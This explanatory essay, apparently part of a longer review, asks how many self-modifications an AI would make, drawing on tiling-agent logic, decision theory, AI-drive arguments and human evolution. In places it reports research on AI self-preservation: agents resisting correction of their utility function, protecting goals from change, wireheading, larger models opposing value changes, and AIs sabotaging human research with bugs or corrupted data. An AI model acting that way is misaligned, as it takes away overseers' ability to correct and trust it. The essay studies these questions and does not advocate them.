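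Suppose an agent A takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe, and is deciding whether to build B, a more capable agent that follows the same rule. A can't check each of B's actions in advance, because B will think of things A can't and learn things A doesn't know. A knows only that every action B takes will be provably safe in *T*. To conclude that B is safe, A has to prove that any action that is provably safe in *T* really is safe.

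By Löb's theorem, A can prove this about an action only if *T* already proves the action safe. If A could prove it about every possible action, *T* would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones, and A's safety rule would be worthless. A therefore can't approve B on these grounds, even though B reasons exactly as A does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle arises when A hands over decisions that it can't examine beforehand. A can still approve a rewrite such as a faster sorting method, because that requires no general trust in *T*.

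### A chain of weaker and weaker systems

An agent can approve a successor that uses a slightly weaker system than its own. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever is provable in *T*₀ is true, let *T*₂ add the same kind of axioms about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*ₙ has the axioms it needs to trust a successor that uses *T*ₙ₋₁, and that successor can trust one that uses *T*ₙ₋₂. After *n* approvals, the latest agent uses *T*₀ and has no axioms for trusting a system as strong as its own, so it can't approve another successor that uses *T*₀.

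This hardly restricts a chain of known length. An agent that needs to approve a billion successors can start with *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. One short rule generates all billion sets of axioms, so nobody has to write them out, and the number one billion takes only 30 bits to store. An AI that rewrote itself a trillion times a second for 100 trillion years would need a starting number with 34 digits.

A high starting point doesn't add a billion separate risks either. If everything provable in *T*₀ is true, then so is everything provable in *T*₁, and the same holds at every higher level. Anyone who trusts ordinary arithmetic has the same reason to trust *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. The designers could also avoid choosing a number by combining the axioms of all these systems. The first agent could then approve a successor at whatever level it thought sufficient. The chain would still have to end, but nobody would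 have fixed its length in advance.

So the Löbian obstacle does not block a long finite chain, and it gives no reason to think that an AI would need one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected to the descending chain for a different reason, which applies however large *n* is. They wanted each agent to approve one like itself, but in this chain every agent is mathematically weaker than its maker. No agent can restore the lost levels, because it would have to approve a successor with a stronger system than its own. It seems odd that an ideally rational agent should have to trust its successor's reasoning less than its own when neither is flawed.

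One of the paper's workarounds, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same system, which includes a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. If κ is greater than zero, an agent may conclude that whatever its successor proves about κ also holds for κ − 1. The agents no longer become weaker from one generation to the next, although κ still acts as a hidden countdown. Another workaround uses an endless sequence of systems with no lowest level, in which each system can prove the next one trustworthy.

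Both workarounds show that the obstacle can be avoided in principle, but Yudkowsky did not claim that they solved the whole problem. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he explained that the paper's method relied on theorems remaining theorems as an agent learns more, and that probable statements lack this property because new evidence can make them improbable. An agent that approves its successor because a plan is 99% likely to work can't assume that the successor will still think so. The paper also left open how an agent with limited computing power should choose among rewrites when it can't find the best one.

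Yudkowsky defended this unrealistic starting point by comparing it to chess. He acknowledged that describing a perfect player with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but argued that anyone who can't give that description is too confused about the game to build such a computer.

### Whether proof is the real difficulty

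Wei Dai doubted that the Löbian obstacle had much to do with self-modification. He imagined an AI that makes all its decisions by proof and will later have the option of blowing up the Earth. Because the AI can't prove that its own proof system is consistent, it can't rule out one day finding a "proof" that blowing up the Earth maximises utility. It therefore can't prove that its continued existence is better than nothing, so it can't decide against destroying itself immediately. The problem arises even if the AI never modifies itself, and Dai concluded that the cause was deciding purely by proof.

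His example also changes what the length of a descending chain measures. If an AI has to trust its own later decisions in the same way it trusts a successor's, it uses up a level with each decision, whether or not it rewrites itself. At a thousand decisions a second, it would use up a billion levels in less than 12 days. The number of levels would then be a poor measure of the number of self-modifications.

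Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the paper at a MIRI workshop, agreed that probabilities seemed to remove the old impossibility results. But he said they left a series of hard problems in their place, because nobody had shown that an agent using probabilities could trust itself either. He described what he and others had proved so far. Let P(*X*) be the probability that a system assigns to a statement *X*, which may itself be about the system's probabilities. For any numbers *a* and *b*, their system satisfies

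P(*X* and *a* < P(*X*) < *b*) < *b* · P(*a* ≤ P(*X*) ≤ *b*)

P(*X* and *a* ≤ P(*X*) ≤ *b*) > *a* · P(*a* < P(*X*) < *b*).

Roughly, if the system learns that it assigns *X* a probability between 60% and 70%, its probability for *X* should then be between 60% and 70%. The inequalities switch between < and ≤ because perfect self-knowledge would lead to paradox. One example is the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 50%". A system that knew it had assigned 40% would see that the sentence was true and that it should have assigned 100%, while one that knew it had assigned 60% would see that the sentence was false. The system can avoid the contradiction by assigning 50% and remaining very slightly unsure whether its probability is above or below that. Christiano didn't think this imprecision mattered much, since computers can't compare such numbers exactly.

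Two larger gaps remained. The system needed a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, which no computer can do. Christiano also couldn't exhibit a system that had this property and was certain of it. The second gap closely resembles the original problem, in which an agent reasons well but can't establish that it does.

Dai thought this work had started with the wrong problem. He pointed out that nobody understood what made one unproved mathematical statement more likely than another, or whether probabilities were even the right way to express such uncertainty. He wanted a "math intuition module" that would expect its own beliefs to become more accurate with more time or memory. An AI with such a module would have a reason to build a more powerful version of itself. Christiano replied that a system needs a notion of truth before it can expect its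 later beliefs to be closer to the truth.

Nick Beckstead, another critic in the thread, asked for a realistic case in which the obstacle would cause trouble. Christiano's standard example was an offer of ten dollars to kill oneself. Beckstead replied that this was a problem only for agents that rely on proofs. He argued that evolution had produced people who aren't hindered by Löb's theorem, and that ordinary AI development would probably produce machines that aren't either. Christiano answered that one could have dismissed formal logic on the same grounds, because people reasoned well before anyone formalised it. He said nobody expected the world to end because an AI couldn't handle the Löbian obstacle. He feared that people might build powerful AI without understanding how it reasoned about itself, and he saw the obstacle as a precise question they would have to answer to understand that.

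Beckstead and Dai make the stronger case about the obstacle itself. It applies to agents that demand proof, and no AI in wide use makes its decisions that way. But an agent still needs a reason to trust a successor whose judgements are only probable, and dropping the demand for proof does not provide one.

### Trust without proof

MIRI's researchers later worked on the two halves of this problem separately. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein call them logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, when one hasn't had time to work it out. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose actions one can't predict in detail.

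The main advance on logical uncertainty came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. It adjusts the prices so that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, it assigns probabilities approaching 1 to the claim that its own axioms won't produce a contradiction in any proof up to a chosen length, even if that length grows very quickly. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the algorithm never proves that its axioms are consistent. It also learns to rely on its later probabilities, so if it finds that it will eventually give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement roughly that probability now.

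That is close to the module Dai had asked for, and unlike Christiano's earlier system it needs no halting oracle. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that may be, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also deals with beliefs rather than actions, so an AI that expects its successor to hold more accurate beliefs still needs a reason to expect the successor to use them for the same goals.

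The general problem was still open in 2019. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a formal account of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. One obstacle is that the agent must reason about itself as another physical part of that world, whereas traditional models place it outside.

The more recent notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* drop the assumption that an agent can predict its own future choices perfectly. Instead, the agent's estimate of the value of those choices may be wrong by up to a small amount, ε. This error does not grow over the course of the argument, so the agent should expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself. But the argument guarantees stability only if ε approaches zero as the agent learns and the bound holds for every self-modification the agent might consider.

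These possible losses add up over a long chain, as the failure chances did in Sinick's series. If the agent learned quickly enough for the possible loss at the *k*th modification to be only ε/*k*², the total would stay below about 1.65ε for a chain of any length. Nobody has shown that a realistic agent would learn that quickly about its own future choices.

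## Agents that maximise a utility function

Sinick asked why an AI would need billions of self-modifications. An AI might make that many even if it didn't need to, because improving itself would help it achieve almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that AIs with goals will tend to study how they work and improve themselves. He calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless designers deliberately counteract them.

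Omohundro doubts that designers could stop an AI from modifying itself. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines an AI that feels nauseous whenever it considers changing its source code. A capable AI would treat the nausea as a problem to solve. It might build other agents to run the improved code, or add a new layer of software on top of its existing code.

He also expects self-improving AIs to express their goals as utility functions and, in almost all cases, to protect those functions from change. For example, an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible can predict that fewer will exist if it stops wanting them. But an AI that expected blackmail might change its utility function so that giving in became the worst possible outcome, and then show blackmailers the change.

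The drive to improve favours more rewrites, but the drive to protect the utility function rules out any that put the goals at too much risk. These drives affect which rewrites an AI would choose to make, but they do not establish how many it would need to pass human intelligence.

### How many rewrites a maximiser would choose

An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. Suppose such an AI can make a series of rewrites that would gain it 8 units of utility, then 4, 2, 1 and so on, and that a failed rewrite would lose it 100. If the chance of failure is *p*, a rewrite that offers a gain of *g* is worth

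(1 − *p*)*g* − 100*p*.

With a 1% chance of failure, the first three rewrites are worth 6.92, 2.96 and 0.98 units. The fourth is worth −0.01, so the AI stops at three. If the chance of failure is one in a million, the AI makes seventeen rewrites, and the last is worth about 0.0001 units.

The three rewrites gain 14 units, and an endless series could never gain more than 16. If passing the best humans required 12 units, two rewrites would be enough, but the AI would still choose to make a third. If it required 20, no number of rewrites would be enough.

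When gains halve each time, making each rewrite ten times safer adds only three or four worthwhile rewrites. For the billionth to be worthwhile, the chance of failure would have to be below one in a number with about 301 million digits. If the gains instead shrank more slowly, from 8 units to 8/2, 8/3 and so on, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per rewrite would allow about 80,000 rewrites, and a chance of one in 12.5 billion would allow a billion.

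A maximiser may also choose a chain of rewrites that it will probably not survive. Suppose each rewrite gains 0.001 units and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A failure ends the chain, erases all earlier gains and subtracts a further 100 units. The AI should continue until it has gained about 900 units, which takes 900,000 rewrites. It has a 59% chance of failing before then, but a 41% chance of gaining 900 units outweighs a 59% chance of losing 100.

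An AI whose goal was easily satisfied might stop much sooner. If 8 units were enough for its task and it stopped looking for improvements once it had them, it would make one rewrite. A maximiser wouldn't necessarily stop early just because its task was easy. If an AI maximises the probability that someone gets a cup of coffee, and that probability is already 99.9%, it still has a reason to raise it to 99.99%. It might do so by learning to repair the coffee machine, or even to deflect meteors. To reduce the number of rewrites, designers would need an AI that stops at a good enough result, or one that loses more by rewriting itself than it gains from such small improvements.

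### Whether an AI would fear its successor

An AI's goals might also keep it from making even the first self-modification. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear AI. (He says that words like "fear" can be read as metaphors for how an AI would act.) A capable AI could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and prevent anyone from shutting it down. Nobody knows how to reliably align such an AI with its maker's intended goals. These problems apply whether the maker is a person or another AI.

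Copying the old AI's goal into the new one may not help. If an AI's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of this goal will try to maximise its own output, and the two will compete for steel.

The AI may also have learned a goal that differs from the one its designers rewarded, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests in a virtual world where each chest required a key. Because keys were always scarce in training, it learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, and a successor trained with the same rewards might come to value casting it. The successor would make more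 paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. The first AI could not simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal would be spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

Whether an AI would act on this danger depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version. Salib considers all six possible orders and expects AIs to recognise the risk first and solve alignment last, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that AIs at roughly human level will refuse to improve themselves until they can do it safely, so progress will pause if the decision is theirs. If he is right, self-improvement would stall at the point where Good expected it to take off.

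Critics replied that many improvements don't carry this risk. People already improve themselves with medication and deliberate practice. An emulated human might accept faster processors or a built-in calculator while refusing changes to the core of its mind. An AI could also gather more knowledge, test each small change, keep backups, and delete its copies after they finish a task.

Salib accepted that some changes are safer than others but doubted that the safest ones would transform an AI's abilities. He also pointed out that an AI whose goals had shifted wouldn't want to restore the backup. That objection is weaker if an unmodified copy decides whether to restore it. In the paper, he argues that better hardware might require projects as large as a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing, and that running much faster could itself change an AI's priorities.

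The critics' reply seems right about the early improvements, where the comparison with humans is strongest. But an AI that was wary of its successor would prefer many small changes that it could check to one large change that it couldn't, so its caution might increase the number of steps.

To succeed, Salib's argument must also apply to nearly every AI. In the LessWrong post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) asked how an AI could improve itself without losing its values, since an AI clever enough to do that might already be clever enough to take over the world. One participant answered that if 99 out of 100 AIs refused to build a more capable successor, the hundredth would build it. Another expected AI companies to have their models do the work anyway, and said earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT had already helped create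 the current ones.

Salib suggests that AIs might coordinate better than people by showing each other their code, and might sabotage human research by adding bugs or corrupting data. But an AI would need a lot of power over its makers to stop them from improving it. Without that power, an AI that refused to modify itself would reduce the number of self-modifications, but people could still make the same changes.

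### Perfectly rational agents

Omohundro's claim that AIs will protect their goals holds for only some kinds of agent. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that at each time step chooses an action and may also replace its utility function or its policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything it has seen and done. They compared three ways the agent might evaluate the future.

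A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at the time, so its best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the highest score. In the researchers' example, a chess-playing AI finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 permanently, after which it has no reason to win.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but overlooks that changing its policy will change its actions. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and might damage itself by accident.

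A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how it will behave after each modification. The chess-playing AI would then leave its utility function alone, because it would foresee playing worse. Let π₁ be the agent's original policy, πₜ the policy it has at time *t*, and Q(*h*, *a*) the value of taking action *a* after history *h*, as judged by the original utility function. If π₁ is optimal, then throughout the agent's life

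Q(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = Q(*h*, π₁(*h*)).

Everitt and colleagues showed that however often a realistic agent has modified itself, its next action is as good by its original standards as the one its original policy would have chosen. This holds even if the agent chooses at random between equally good options. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered an agent that modifies itself only for a definite gain.

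The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent always finds the best action, knows what each modification will do, and has a utility function that neither rewards nor punishes modification as such. Everitt and colleagues call the agent's good performance "nearly tautological". Such an agent would resist correction if its designers had made a mistake in the utility function, and it might rewrite itself to stop learning if they meant it to learn its values gradually.

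Like Schmidhuber's theorem, this theorem doesn't give the number of self-modifications needed. The agent it describes needs none, since its original policy is already the best possible. It shows how an agent could keep its goals through a long chain of changes, but leaves out why real agents would make them, which is that they are imperfect. Like Yudkowsky's definition, it doesn't count ordinary learning as self-modification.

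### Imperfect agents

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) found that one kind of mistake the agent makes can grow exponentially, even if it is small at every step.

Their agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility per time step and values later utility less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, one unit at the next step is worth 0.99 units now, and the most the agent can expect from its whole future is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 units. Now suppose it sometimes chooses an action that falls short of the best by up to ε. The researchers proved that by step *t*, self-modification may have reduced the value of its remaining future by up to about

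min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss grows because of discounting. A modification that will do harm much later looks almost harmless now, so the agent may accept it as a small mistake. The harm is no longer discounted when it occurs.

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the possible loss is about 0.011 at step 10, 1 unit at around step 460, and the full 100 units at around step 920. Making ε ten thousand times smaller only doubles the number of steps before the agent could lose everything. A short chain of self-modifications is therefore fairly safe for such an agent, but a billion steps would require an extremely small ε. These results depend heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. If it discounted the future by only one part in a billion per step, its possible loss after a billion steps would be about 2.7ε.

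Other imperfections don't compound in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor will reject any modification that looks worse by its own standards, so its original error doesn't grow. The loss may still be severe. With γ at 0.99, an error of up to 0.01 in the utility function could lose the agent about 2 of the 100 units, while errors of up to 0.01 in its beliefs could lose it as much as 99.5.

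These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody can correct it. They suspect that more realistic models would show similar exponential growth but haven't proved it. Their result still points to a danger that the usual survival calculation leaves out, which is that a long chain of modifications can end badly even if no single modification fails.

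### Goals that are meant to change

Everitt's realistic agent tries to keep its utility function fixed. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel instead considers an AI that is supposed to improve its goals as it learns, as people do. Its goal, G, is to do something beneficial, create an improved goal, G₁, in the spirit of G, and fulfil G₁. G₁ contains the same instruction, so it leads to G₂, G₃ and so on.

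Small departures from the original spirit might accumulate over this series of goals. Goertzel suggests that the series may instead converge, with each goal eventually becoming almost identical to the one before. The limit would be a goal that contains itself, which ordinary set theory forbids but a consistent alternative allows. He compares the series to the Koch snowflake, a fractal built by starting with a triangle and repeatedly adding smaller points along its edges. The first few shapes look quite different from each other, but the hundredth looks almost the same as the next.

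Goertzel sketched a way to measure the distance between goals and thought it plausible that the series would converge, but did not prove it. Even if it does, most of the change could happen at the beginning. He acknowledges that the argument does not show that an AI starting with human values will end up with values people would recognise. It suggests only that a late member of the series could expect its successors to resemble it, so the first few steps would matter more to people than the billion that followed.

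An agent's goal may not converge even if each self-modification changes it less than the last. If the changes shrink too slowly and all point in the same direction, the goal can drift without limit.

### Whether an AI would have a utility function

All of these arguments assume that an AI has fairly stable goals. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Sinick doubted that the first AGI would have a mathematically defined utility function. Humans were the only known example of general intelligence, so his best guess was that the AGI would consist of many interacting specialised modules. He agreed that its values might drift dangerously, but thought preventing this would have little in common with MIRI's research.

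Sinick illustrated his view by estimating the chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index would be 2 two weeks later. One part of his mind recalled that the index was unpredictable, another that there were ten possible digits, and a third combined these thoughts into an answer of 10%. He didn't think he was following a single well-defined utility function.

Yudkowsky answered that "interacting specialized modules" was a case of "Selling Nonapples", his phrase for promoting a design by what it is not. We learn little about how an AI thinks from knowing that it has modules, just as we don't learn what something is from knowing that it isn't an apple. He added that some early flying machines had feathers and beaks and didn't work very well.

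This is a fair criticism of Sinick's proposal as a design, but it doesn't show that an AGI would have a utility function. The two descriptions are also compatible, because a collection of modules might make choices that closely fit a utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns the highest possible utility whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes, so in that sense every agent has one. Even a thermostat maximises utility by that standard, but it already has the highest possible utility and so has no reason to improve itself. Omohundro's argument requires a narrower sense, in which the AI has stable preferences about the world that guide what it does.

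Participants in the discussion that KvmanThinking started disagreed about whether a system that can improve itself would have a utility function that made it preserve its values. One asked why anyone should be confident that it would. Another thought that repeated self-modification would tend to lead to a system with such a utility function, but could begin with something much less coherent, such as a human or a language model.

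Research on language models offers some evidence. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that models' preferences fit utility functions, and that the fit improved with model size. The method assigns each outcome an average utility with some random variation, so a model can occasionally choose the outcome it usually ranks lower. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes similar findings and adds that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, much as Omohundro would predict.

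But a model that states consistent preferences may not be motivated by them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would produce better work when offered outcomes they had ranked highly. They concluded that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that those preferences act as incentives or affect what a model does elsewhere.

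Models are also inconsistent when they judge what someone else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay. The answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This counts against assuming that a model uses one consistent utility function when it acts for somebody, though it doesn't contradict Mazeika's findings, which concern the models' own preferences.

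Omohundro's argument therefore gives only weak reason to expect present language models to start a long chain of self-modifications on their own. They might still carry one out if someone told them to, and its length would then depend mainly on the instructions.

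## Human evolution and the growth of a child's mind

People are the only known example of human-level intelligence, and two different processes produced it. Over millions of years, evolution changed the brain that babies are born with. Each child then develops an adult mind over about twenty years, with almost no change to its genes. Our ancestors did not choose how evolution changed their brains, and although children do much of their own learning, they never redesign the brain they learn with. Sinick was thinking of individual people when he doubted that an AI would need billions of self-modifications. The participant who replied that human intelligence had required billions of modifications was counting evolution.

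### How many genetic changes came one after another

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is roughly 250,000 generations at 25 years each. There were far more genetic changes than generations. When geneticists compared the two genomes in 2005, they found about 35 million single-letter differences in the DNA, and about half of those changes would have happened on the human side. Most have no noticeable effect, and many spread through the population at the same time, so the number of sequential steps is much smaller than the number of changes.

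In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated how quickly selection could replace one version of a gene with another. For the new version to take over, carriers of the old one have to die early or leave fewer children. Haldane calculated that a typical replacement requires about 30 such deaths for every member of the population, spread over many generations. If selection can remove 10% of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations, and about 830 replacements can happen in 250,000 generations.

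Haldane warned that his conclusions would probably need drastic revision. In 1968, the biologists John Maynard Smith and John Sved each argued that his limit was too strict, because he had counted a separate set of deaths for each gene. If an animal dies because it carries inferior versions of ten genes, its death helps to replace all ten versions. Selection can therefore replace many genes at once, and the total could be well above 830.

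This correction doesn't remove the limit on sequential changes, which Yudkowsky (2013) discusses in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Suppose gene version B helps only animals that already have version A. Selection can't favour B much until A is common, and if version C requires both, it has to wait for B. In a population of *N* animals, a version that gives its carriers a fitness advantage of *s* takes about

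2 ln(*N*)/*s*

generations to spread to everyone. In Yudkowsky's example, a version with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. The table applies the formula to a population of the same size over 250,000 generations.

| Fitness advantage | Generations to spread | Sequential steps in 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,600 | 95 |
| 3% | 875 | 286 |
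| 10% | about 260 | 953 |

If the next version can start to spread once half the population has the previous one, the chain can be about twice as long. But the table leaves out the wait for each useful mutation to appear. A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading, so on average it has to arise about 17 times before it spreads. A reasonable guess is that the human line has taken a few hundred sequential steps since the split, and a billion is impossible.

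Counting over a longer evolutionary history gives a larger number of steps. Yudkowsky guesses that between 100 million and 100 billion generations separate people from their ancestors at the time of the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago. At 875 generations per step, that allows between 114,000 and 114 million steps. Reaching a billion would probably require including the microbes that came before animals.

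### What the changes did to the brain

A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres and a human's is about 1,350, a little over three times as large. (Yudkowsky puts the ratio at around four.) If this growth had happened in 286 equal steps, each would have enlarged the brain by about 0.4%.

The human brain also has much the same layout as other primate brains. In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted the cells in four human brains and found an average of 86 billion neurons, about the number expected in a primate brain of that size. Yudkowsky thinks serial depth explains why the brain was redesigned so little. Even if selection for intelligence became much stronger, a few hundred thousand generations were too few to build a complicated new organ with interdependent parts.

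Geneticists have found some of the steps. In 2015, Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues described the effects of *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that humans have and chimpanzees lack. It arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. A later change to a single DNA letter altered how cells read the copy and gave its protein a new function. When the researchers put the gene into mouse embryos, the embryos made more of the cells that produce neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Mouse brains are normally smooth, but some of these developed folds.

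The single-letter change could have this effect only because the copy already existed, so this gene's history includes at least two sequential steps. Another human gene, *SRGAP2C*, is a copy of a copy, and it slows the development of synapses, the connections between neurons. Nobody knows how much either gene added to human intelligence, so the number of steps is easier to estimate than the gain from each.

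### Whether small changes brought large gains

Yudkowsky infers that evolution didn't need rapidly increasing effort to improve intelligence. By his dates, *Homo erectus* came 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an ancestor with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and modern humans came 1.8 million years after *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

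Nobody can measure the gain in intelligence over each interval, and selection for intelligence probably became stronger, which weakens this comparison. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that stronger selection couldn't have compensated for mutations that did less and less good. If the advantage from each mutation had fallen from 3% to 0.003%, a mutation would have had only a 0.006% chance of spreading and would have taken about 875,000 generations to do so, longer than the history of the human line. However, this argument limits how far a mutation's effect on fitness could have fallen, not its effect on intelligence. If early humans strongly preferred clever mates, for instance, a tiny improvement in thinking could have brought many more children.

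The evolution of human intelligence might also have depended on luck. Intelligence may almost never evolve, but we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which would take ten or a hundred hours on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if some locks were much harder than others. An evolutionary step that needed extraordinary luck should likewise have taken up a large part of Earth's history. The step from apes to humans took only a few million years, so any such luck probably came before there were apes.

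### How much of the gain came from culture

Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and pass on what they learn, so the fact that only humans have walked on the Moon doesn't show that one human brain is vastly more capable than one chimpanzee brain. The economist Robin Hanson, who argues against Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), gives much of the credit for human success to culture, which lets people copy and build on each other's discoveries.

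The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a detailed case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers learned from local people to eat nardoo, a fern, but didn't copy the full preparation method, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They ate plenty of it and still wasted away. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge that the local people had accumulated over generations.

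Henrich also draws on *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children and chimpanzees. Both groups got about two thirds of the answers right in tests of space, quantity and cause. In social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about three quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third. This suggests that people start out with a special talent for acquiring culture. Other advantages could still emerge later, since two-year-olds have most of their mental growth ahead of them.

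Yudkowsky considers whether culture was a one-time gain that an AI could not repeat. He answers that chimpanzees who could transfer skills from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans have already gained most of the benefits of sharing knowledge. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could read each other's thoughts would share it far better, so people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold. But he acknowledges that the first 1% could be worth more than the rest, since a hundred million people who share knowledge badly might still achieve more than a thousand who share it perfectly.

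Both sides can be partly right, because culture requires a brain that can absorb it, and Henrich thinks that genes and culture shaped each other. But the more culture contributed, the less the few hundred genetic steps added to intelligence by themselves. Culture also allows a much longer chain of steps. Yudkowsky calculates that a conversation that began 150,000 years ago, with one remark every five seconds, would now contain about a trillion remarks in sequence. But few remarks improve anyone's thinking, and a child doesn't have to repeat the chain, because it can learn in an afternoon what its ancestors took centuries to discover.

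### Whether evolution is a good model of AI training

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that the apparent leap from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence of how AI will progress. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology or do science, so small changes could make a great difference once selection began to favour those abilities. AI developers, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful for such work, and are likely to find the easy improvements early. If Christiano is right, an AI would probably take more steps to surpass human intelligence, with smaller gains from each, than the human example suggests.

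Quintin Pope makes a different objection in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Evolution can change only the genome, which sets up a brain and its basic drives. The brain then learns for a lifetime, and before culture, nearly everything it had learned was lost when its owner died. Progress became much faster when people began to pass on a large part of their knowledge, because far less was lost with each death. AI training has no similar loss to eliminate, since it changes a network's weights directly and developers can save the result.

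Pope's argument applies best to what a system learns in training. If the system also discovers things while doing a task and then discards them, the same waste remains on a smaller scale, and keeping those discoveries could bring a sudden gain. But this would mean changing what the system remembers, which might take only one step.

Yudkowsky uses evolution mainly to judge how hard intelligence is to design. He notes that evolution has rarely produced a freely rotating wheel because the intermediate stages are hard to reach, while an engineer can imagine the whole wheel and then build it. He therefore expects designing intelligence to be no harder for human engineers than it was for evolution. This supports the claim that people could build a human-level AI in fewer steps than evolution took, which could be true even if Christiano and Pope are right about the pace of progress.

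### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing estimated that about sixty people, each writing 1,000 digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to program an adult mind. He proposed dividing the work as nature does, by programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with very little mechanism and a lot of blank paper. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates that educating such a machine would take less than 1% of the work of programming an adult one.

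Finding the right mechanism could still take many attempts. Turing compared this search to evolution, with the programmer's judgement in place of natural selection, but he expected it to go faster because a programmer who notices a weakness can look for its cause. People would make all of the changes to the mechanism before the machine's education began, so none of the changes would be self-modifications.

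Turing also considered how a machine could change its own rules if fixed rules determined everything it did. He answered that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which hold temporarily, and he compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. His distinction is close to the one between a learning algorithm and the weights it adjusts. How well it fits a human child depends on which changes in the brain alter the notebook's mechanism and which fill its pages.

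### What changes as a child grows up

Learning changes the strength of synapses. When one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them tends to strengthen, and other patterns of activity weaken it. These changes are the closest human equivalent of weight updates. If all the changes in one second count as a single update, a person has made about 630 million updates by age 20 and a billion by age 32. So people may well make a billion sequential modifications of this kind, although they make none of the deliberate changes to low-level algorithms that Yudkowsky meant.

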